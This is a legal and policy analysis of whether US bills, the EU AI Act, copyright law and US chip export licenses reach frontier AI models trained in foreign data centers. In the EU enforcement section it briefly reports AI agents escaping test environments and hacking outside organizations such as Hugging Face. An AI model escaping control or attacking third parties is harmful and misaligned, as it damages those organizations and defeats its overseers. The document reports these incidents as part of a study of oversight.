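The other proposals are harder to compare because they are less complete. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act without bill text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Whether either would cover a foreign subsidiary will depend on the definitions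 in the full bill text.

The Senate was still drafting its own framework in September. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked senators to include binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The coalition did not mention training abroad in the letter, which suggests it did not consider offshoring an urgent problem.

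The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A ban gives a company far more reason to leave than a reporting duty does. If the ban covered only work on American soil, American companies could continue elsewhere, so whether it applied abroad would matter more than for any other proposal.

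### The presumption that federal law stops at the border

Federal statutes face the same kind of presumption as state laws. Courts apply them only within the United States unless Congress clearly intended them to apply abroad. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), an American working in Saudi Arabia for an American company sued for employment discrimination. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because Congress had not clearly extended the law to jobs abroad. Within eight months, Congress amended the law, which now protects American citizens who work abroad for American employers or their foreign subsidiaries.

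The court set out a fuller method in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A judge first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. If there is none, the judge identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

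The foreign investors in *Morrison* had bought an Australian bank's shares on foreign exchanges and alleged a fraud that began at the bank's mortgage business in Florida. They lost because the court decided that the securities law focused on share trades, and theirs had taken place abroad. *RJR Nabisco* concerned an alleged money-laundering scheme involving cigarettes. The court held that the federal racketeering statute could apply to some crimes committed abroad, but that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries suffered in the United States. One section of a law can therefore apply abroad even if another does not.

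The FRONTIER Act's reference to "foreign commerce" is weak evidence that it applies to training abroad, because the securities law in *Morrison* also mentioned foreign commerce and the court found the mention insufficient. The government would have a better case under the second step because, as with the state laws, any failure to publish or report would occur at the San Francisco firm's headquarters. A court can treat that failure as conduct in the United States.

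An emergency order to halt a training run in Abu Dhabi would be more open to challenge. The firm would argue that the section focuses on developing the model, and that this happens on chips in the Emirates. The government would answer that the people directing the development are in San Francisco. One sentence in the statute stating that it applies to training "wherever conducted" would remove most of this uncertainty for American companies.

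### How two definitions treat a subsidiary

Even a law that clearly applies abroad has to identify whom it binds. Suppose Congress were choosing between two definitions of a developer:

- Definition A: a company organized under US law, including its foreign branches, that conducts a training run above 10^26 operations anywhere.
- Definition B: a company organized under US law that conducts such a run anywhere, either itself or through any company it controls.

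Definition A follows BIS's 2024 proposal but leaves out its provisions on individuals. Definition B adds a test for control, as Congress did when it amended the employment law in 1991. The table applies both definitions and the July text of the FRONTIER Act to a training run in Abu Dhabi.

| Who conducts the run | Definition A | Definition B | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The San Francisco firm's own branch | Covered | Covered | Covered, at least for reporting |
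| An Emirati subsidiary, on machines it owns, with researchers in San Francisco starting the run | Parent probably covered | Parent covered | Parent covered, at least for reporting |
| An Emirati subsidiary that plans and starts the run with its own staff | Not covered | Parent covered | Unclear |
| An independent Emirati company | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

The FRONTIER Act is unclear in the third case because the subsidiary, not the parent, initiated the training and trained the model. If the subsidiary licenses the model to its parent in California, it probably operates in foreign commerce, but a court might still apply the presumption to a foreign company acting in its own country. Definition B largely avoids this question because it places the duty on the parent, which American courts can easily reach.

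Definition B also has a weakness. If control means owning more than half of the shares, the San Francisco firm could avoid the definition by taking 49% of an Emirati joint venture and obtaining the right to use its models. Congress could count other forms of control, such as the power to appoint directors or a contract that gives the firm the weights. It could also cover models sold or used in the United States, which would include the independent Emirati company's models if it wanted American customers.

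### What preemption could leave uncovered

Congress can override state law on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the advocacy group Public Knowledge and others criticized the draft, they narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addresses, and Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The July version has no expiry date.

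The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state could still argue that an obligation already in force is not "new", and a court would give the statute's wording more weight than a sponsor's summary.

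The exchange might well increase oversight of a large American company that runs its own training, because the federal duties are stricter in several ways. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal act. States would also keep their general laws, so California could probably continue its nuisance and unfair competition case against OpenAI.

The bill frees more companies from state law than it places under federal law. Its duties apply to frontier developers that operate in interstate or foreign commerce. Its preemption clause applies to obligations on any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, regardless of how much compute the model uses and whether or not the bill's duties apply to that entity.

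Suppose the San Francisco firm's Emirati subsidiary trains a model with its own staff, and a court decides that the FRONTIER Act does not cover the subsidiary. Without the federal act, California could have tried to apply SB 53, which covers anyone who trains a frontier model, though it would have had difficulty bringing a foreign company into its courts. But the subsidiary could now argue that the federal act bars California from enforcing SB 53's duties. If that argument succeeded, the subsidiary would owe no frontier safety duties under either law.

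Domestic training could fall into the same kind of gap. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If officials raised it to 10^27 operations, developers whose models fell between 10^26 and 10^27 would no longer have federal duties, and states could not reinstate their own requirements.

Courts do not always prevent such gaps. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Supreme Court held that federal bankruptcy law barred Puerto Rico from creating its own procedure for restructuring its public utilities' debts, even though the utilities could not use the federal procedure. They had no procedure available until Congress passed a special law later that month.

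The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants Congress to set a minimum and let the states add to it, which would avoid the problem. Public Knowledge signed that letter even though it supports the FRONTIER Act. If Congress prefers a single national standard, it could displace a state duty only where the federal act imposes a corresponding duty on the same developer for the same model. California could then still apply SB 53 to a foreign subsidiary that the federal law does not cover.

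## Do European rules reach models trained elsewhere?

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company puts it on the European market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. If the San Francisco firm sells a model in Europe, its duties are the same whether it trained the model in Abu Dhabi or in Paris. The Act does much less to regulate a model that the firm uses only internally or keeps out of Europe. Under copyright law, by contrast, a claim over training can fail because the copying took place in another country.

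### A law that follows the sale

Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, whether based in the EU or in a third country (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give examples such as access through a programming interface, a download or a chatbot built on the model. A model offered to users in Berlin can therefore fall under the Act even if it runs on a server in the Emirates.

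The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A parent company that commissioned a model from its Emirati subsidiary and sold it in Europe under its own brand would therefore be the provider, which closes the gap that the American definitions leave for subsidiaries.

Conversely, a company that trained a model in France but offered it only to Americans would not have placed it on the EU market, so the Act's duties for models would generally not apply.

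### From the training run to the release

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. All providers of general-purpose models must provide some documentation, but the safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. If the provider of such a model is based outside the EU, its main duties come in this order.

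| Stage | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Before the run or early in it | Notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that the model will pass it |
| During development and afterwards | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Before release in the EU | Prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and appoint a representative in the EU |
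| After release | Keep the documentation current and report serious incidents without undue delay |

The duty to protect physical infrastructure applies to foreign clusters. If the San Francisco firm stores its weights in Abu Dhabi, it has to secure the building and machines there, even though the Emirati operator controls who can enter.

The authorized representative gives the Commission someone in the EU to contact. That person or company must check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years after release and hand it over on request. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission's AI Office why. This is a useful safeguard, but the representative will know only what the provider chooses to share about its work outside the EU.

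Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### Duties that start before anything is sold

The Act applies because a model is sold, but some of its duties concern training done months before the sale. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread evenly over 100 days, would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after two days. In its guidelines, the Commission expects a provider to estimate the total even before the main training run begins. A firm that expects to pass the threshold would then have to notify the Commission around the time training starts.

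Article 2(8), however, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. A company with nothing on the market could argue that it is not yet a provider and does not have to give notice. But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the risk duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

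The text supports both positions. The exclusion is broad, but the two-week deadline for a model that "will" pass the threshold would make little sense if the duty could never begin during training. On the most workable reading, a firm planning a European release has duties from the start, and the Commission can enforce them once the release happens. A firm that was genuinely undecided about releasing in Europe would have a better argument for waiting to comply.

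In practice, a firm that wants European customers has to prepare for the rules during training. Its documentation must describe how it trained and tested the model, and it can't monitor a training run that has already ended.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets out what this preparation involves. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused in July 2025. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

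A signatory writes a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. Before release, it also gives the AI Office a report on the model that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations and safeguards. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the report must also cover how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Signatories also promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. That promise would apply to the training itself for a run in Abu Dhabi, and none of the three US state laws requires it in those terms.

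The Code is also stricter about stolen weights than the state laws are. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, even if nobody is hurt. But the reporting period starts only when the company learns of the breach, as it does under the state laws.

The Commission, like the American states, might not learn where a model was trained. The Act requires developers to document the number of operations, the training time and the energy consumed, but it does not expressly require the location, so the AI Office would probably have to ask for it.

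### Models that stay off the European market

Suppose the San Francisco firm trains a model in Abu Dhabi and gives it only to its own researchers. California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but the AI Act does not, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) conflict on whether the Act covers it.

Recital 97, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal work, could supply its customers without that work, and does not affect anyone's rights by it. But *Recital 97* then states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is unclear whether "always" overrides the exemption for internal use or only means that such models get no special leniency once they are on the market.

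Pistillo, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, calls the matter an open question but sets out several ways the Act could cover internal deployment. One relies on the rule that a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into a system it puts into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

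On that argument, the model could come under the Act if the firm gave it to engineers in its Paris office as a coding assistant. The firm could avoid this by limiting access to staff in San Francisco. Pistillo also considers a provision on systems whose output is used in the EU, which might matter if the assistant wrote code for products sold there. That provision refers to AI systems, so applying it to a model that never leaves the company would extend it considerably.

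The Act also excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that this covers an internal model that helps design its successor. Under Pistillo's reading, the exclusion would cover only models made specifically for science and used for nothing else, so a model that also helped the legal department or wrote commercial software would not qualify. Even so, companies would have the strongest case for excluding the most sensitive internal use, which is using AI to speed up AI research.

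A developer can also avoid the duties by withholding a model from Europe, as companies have done with some products. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a European product becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties. That company would then have to document training it had no part in. Few companies could do that without the developer's help, so the exclusion would probably keep the product out of Europe as well.

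### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

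These powers govern access to the European market. The Commission could keep the San Francisco firm's model out of Europe, but it could not send inspectors into the Abu Dhabi data center without Emirati consent. The Act also contains nothing like the emergency order in the American FRONTIER Act bill, which could halt development itself. If the firm had already decided to do without European customers, it would lose no revenue from a ban on sales there.

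The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission has therefore treated foreign developers as within its reach from the beginning.

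The Commission's power to act on tests is more contentious. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. In one case, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began in a test environment. A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

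Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording. Placing on the market means supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Act's research exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-in hardly fits that definition. The Commission has a stronger case if the escaped model, or a version of it, is later sold in Europe, because it can then ask how the provider managed the risks during development.

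If the courts accepted the official's theory, it would not matter where the test took place. An agent that escaped from a cluster in Abu Dhabi and damaged a European company would fall under the Act just as one from California would.

According to Soares, the Commission has already said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The lawmaker Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Commission depends heavily on company disclosures and has limited capacity of its own. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

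Amendments to the Act came into force on July 27, 2026, shortly before the new powers. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and added two prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that lawmakers rolled back nothing already in force. The amendments did not change the territorial scope, the 10^25 threshold, the research exclusion or the safety duties for models. Lawmakers could also have resolved the uncertainty about internal use, but they did not.

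### Copyright and the place of training

A British case shows what can happen when a law does depend on where training takes place. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for copying millions of its images to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom. Although Stability is a London company, by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the country, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, and it dropped the claim.

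Getty did so only after closing arguments. The judge ruled in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (The National Archives) that the order should record this, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided whether training infringes copyright.

Getty also made an argument that depended on the model being brought into Britain. British law forbids a company to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe that the article is one. An article made abroad can count if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The rule was designed for things like pirated books. Like the AI Act, it applies when a product enters the market.

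The High Court rejected this argument on November 4, 2025. It accepted that an article could be intangible, like a file, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce the images is not a copy of them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over images generated with its watermark. The judge gave it permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, as Tobitt (2025) reported. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, training abroad will protect developers much less, because British courts could treat imported weights as if the developer had made them in Britain.

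A week later, a Munich court reached a different result on different facts, in a case the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. The court held that a model which had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them. If a court takes that view, a rights holder can sue over the copies in the weights no matter where the model was trained.

### Recital 106

The AI Act tries to apply European copyright standards to foreign training without relying on either theory. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must respect opt-outs, which rights holders use to forbid automated copying of their works that EU law would otherwise allow. Recital 106 states that this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated purpose is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in the European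 market through lower copyright standards elsewhere.

Under the recital, the San Francisco firm would still need a policy if it moved the copying to Abu Dhabi. But the location rule appears only in the recital, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital has no binding force and cannot override the articles. Article 53 itself requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright". If EU copyright law doesn't cover copying in the Emirates, the firm can argue that a policy of complying with that law requires nothing there.

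Critics can also reasonably object on principle that the EU is exporting its copyright choices to other jurisdictions. Copyright is territorial, so each country decides what may be copied within its borders. Singapore, for example, lets companies copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access to them, and contracts cannot take that permission away. A company could follow Singapore's law exactly and still fall short of what the EU expects.

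The best reply is that the Act, like California's pork law, sets a condition of sale. It does not make the copying in Singapore unlawful there or let a photographer sue over it in Europe, and if the company stays out of the European market, it can ignore the condition. That answers the objection about territory better than the one about wording. The EU could settle the wording objection by moving the sentence from the recital into Article 53.

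Compliance with even a clear rule would be hard to check. Under another recital, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, but does not assess compliance work by work. If a firm's crawler in Abu Dhabi ignored a photographer's opt-out, the photographer could complain to the AI Office but might have trouble proving that the firm had used a particular picture.

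## Can US chip export licenses be used to oversee data centers abroad?

The US government can set conditions for a data center in Abu Dhabi because its chips need a US export license. The conditions it has made public are meant to prevent chip smuggling and model theft, and almost none concern whether the models are safe. A data center in California needs no export license, so a San Francisco firm would come under more federal control if it built in Abu Dhabi instead.

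### How a license works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS restrict exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The controls cover shipments from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Nvidia's chips can need a license even if they ship directly from Taiwan to the Gulf.

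Whether a chip needs a license depends on its performance, its destination and its buyer. BIS measures performance as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The strictest controls apply to data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Nvidia's H100 from 2022 has about 15,800. An H100 needs a license for export to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but not to Norway or Japan unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

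An application normally goes through these steps:

1. The exporter applies to BIS, naming the chips, the buyer and the end user. The applicant can be a chip designer, a server maker or a cloud company such as Microsoft that is equipping its own data center.
2. Within nine days, BIS refers the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to give their recommendations.
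3. If the departments disagree, a committee with a BIS chair decides. A department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The limit for the whole process is 90 days, but the clock stops while BIS waits for an inspection or for assurances from a foreign government.
4. BIS refuses the application, approves it or approves it with conditions.
5. The exporter passes the conditions on, in writing, to the companies they bind.

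A license usually lasts four years, and BIS can change, suspend or revoke it without notice. A company that breaks a condition risks a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years.

An Emirati operator without American assets might ignore a fine, but BIS can also cut it off from American technology. It would then get no new chips, and American companies could not service the ones it had. The operator accepts the license conditions because it wants the chips, and this gives BIS influence over a company that no US safety law covers.

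### The 2024 program and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS opened its validated end-user program to data centers on October 2, 2024. Under the program, BIS approves a foreign customer once, so exporters don't need a separate license for every shipment. The data center has to meet high standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". The program lets BIS examine a site and its customers before the chips arrive, which none of the US state laws does.

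On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. An exception covered 18 allies and partners. Hogan Lovells (2025) advised that companies generally had to comply from May 15, 2025, and that validated data centers would have to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026.

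The rule would also have limited offshoring directly. A large American cloud company could have gotten one authorization to build data centers in most of the world, but only if it kept at least half of its AI computing in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. These limits would have applied whether the company was going abroad for electricity or to avoid safety rules.

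The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (April 2025) objected that the rule set country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", regardless of how customers used them or how large their clusters were. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

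### The approvals for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

With the worldwide rule gone, the administration negotiated country by country. Microsoft already had some export licenses for the UAE, where it had agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42. Those licenses had come slowly; Transformer, citing the Financial Times, reported in late 2024 that Microsoft was still waiting in mid-September for permission to ship some of the components.

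Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in a company blog post in November 2025 that Microsoft had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, to the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. He said that in September 2025 it received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of much newer GB300 chips.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, that many chips would take about five weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the training compute threshold in the US state laws. Both companies may, however, use the chips mainly to serve customers.

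The department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish those requirements. More is known about the May 2025 agreement with the UAE, in which the Emirati government promised to prevent the diversion of American technology and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

One public commitment mentions how companies develop AI. When Microsoft announced its investment in G42, it said the two companies had made a binding agreement, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments, on the secure and "responsible" development of AI. They did not publish the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible" means testing models for dangerous abilities or something much vaguer.

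### The rules of 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on some sales to China by moving chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). The public conditions for applicants were unusually detailed. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says applicants had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders. A vendor's summary, Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, also lists customer checks, a 50% cap on volume and third-party testing. BIS has thus shown that it can require an outside test before a sale, although this test covers the chips and not the models that customers train on them.

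In guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) discussed in June, BIS reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license for advanced chips wherever it is located. A foreign data center could still buy chips for itself and rent them to a Chinese customer. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

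The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that position on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will supply "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, those chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to far smaller clusters than frontier training requires.

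The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the operator may then need a license even if it had no part in the original export. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use. It has therefore begun to regulate data centers by who uses the chips and what they run, and a safety rule would need similar distinctions.

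The rule added a license requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The San Francisco firm could therefore build in Malaysia without a license, but it would still need one in Abu Dhabi because the exemption does not extend to the UAE.

The rule also lets Washington pressure host governments. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. A government that wants a large AI industry has a strong reason to take that warning seriously.

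### What the public conditions cover

The table sorts the known conditions by the problem they address. Some come from programs or agreements, and a given license may not include them. "Diversion" means a forbidden user gets or uses the chips, and "theft" means someone steals model weights or other secrets.

| Condition | Source | Diversion | Theft | Model safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 2024 data center program | Yes | Yes | No |
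| Cybersecurity | 2024 data center program | Partly | Yes | No |
| Assurances from the host government | 2024 data center program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain approvals | Probably | Probably | Unknown |
| Protection against diversion | US–UAE agreement | Yes | No | No |
| Investment in US data centers | US–UAE agreement | No | No | No |
| "Responsible" AI development | Microsoft–G42 agreement | No | No | Possibly |
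| Customer checks | January and November 2026 rules | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on Chinese access | November 2026 rule | Yes | No | No |
| Reports on chips for US companies | November 2026 rule, five countries | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party testing of chips | January 2026 rule, sales to China | Yes | No | No |
| Volume cap and protection of US supply | January 2026 rule, sales to China | No | No | No |

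According to Transformer, G42 also said it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not do business with companies on the US export control list.

Protecting a model's weights from theft helps safety somewhat, because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. But a developer could meet every condition in the table that clearly applies to its data center and still train a model that helps people make biological weapons, without testing it or telling anyone.

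The licenses may contain further conditions, but the 2018 act keeps license information confidential unless the government decides that publishing it is in the national interest. Committees of Congress can obtain the information, but the public does not know who may use G42's chips, what G42 has to report or how often inspectors may visit. A license could already include a safety condition, but nobody outside the government and the companies involved could check whether anyone was following it.

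### Inspecting a foreign data center

BIS enforces license conditions with a small staff. In recent years it has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, including one in the UAE. They and other officials carry out more than a thousand checks a year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to chips. Officers need the host government's cooperation to visit a data center, though BIS can restrict exports to companies it cannot check.

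An inspector can count the chips and check them against the license, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. They look the same whether they are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, so BIS would need usage records from the operator and an explanation from the developer.

Smugglers have exploited the weaknesses in this system. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with false paperwork. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were bringing computers with his company's chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

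Smuggling should be harder from a large licensed cluster than from a chain of small resellers. Brookings notes that H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, but the GB300s approved for the Gulf usually come in racks that weigh more than a ton. An operator that removed thousands of these chips would also risk its future supply. The operator could more easily let a forbidden customer log in remotely, and counting chips would not reveal that.

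### Tracking chips and customers

Software can check a chip's location more often than inspectors can. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out its chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and signal travel times to locate chips, and it covers more than 100,000 of them.

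A chip's response time limits how far away it can be because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within one millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research center CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip has gone from Abu Dhabi to China, but the method might not detect a move to another building in the same city.

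The annual defense bill may require some form of tracking. According to Faisal, congressional leaders have agreed to include three chip bills, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose location signals, inspections or statements from companies.

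The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement on November 30, which makes Foster's account more believable.

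The bill's inspections could be weak. The version that a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator could move whatever it wanted to hide before a predictable visit. Commerce could solve this by writing surprise visits into its regulations. The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

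The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills would require a data center to report a dangerous model.

For safety oversight, knowing who rents the chips matters more than knowing exactly where they are. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office, and the reporting duty depended on the AI executive order that President Trump revoked.

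The November 2026 rule brings back some customer checks by requiring data centers to investigate whether companies from the restricted countries own or control their customers. Nvidia goes further and now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before allocating any chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Such lists would be very useful to a regulator looking for large training runs, but they belong to a private company that collects them to manage sales and comply with export rules.

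### Should licenses include safety duties?

BIS could require the operator in Abu Dhabi to report any training run above 10^26 operations. It could also require the developer to report thefts of weights and losses of control within 72 hours, or to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the model. BIS and the center are both part of the Commerce Department, so the department would not need to create a new evaluation body.

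Export licenses give BIS a great deal of leverage to oversee data centers abroad, because the developer and the data center both need the chips and need new ones every few years. BIS can also act fast. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, with public comments to follow. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. By contrast, Illinois's AI law takes effect almost six months after the governor signed it, and the FRONTIER Act is still in committee.

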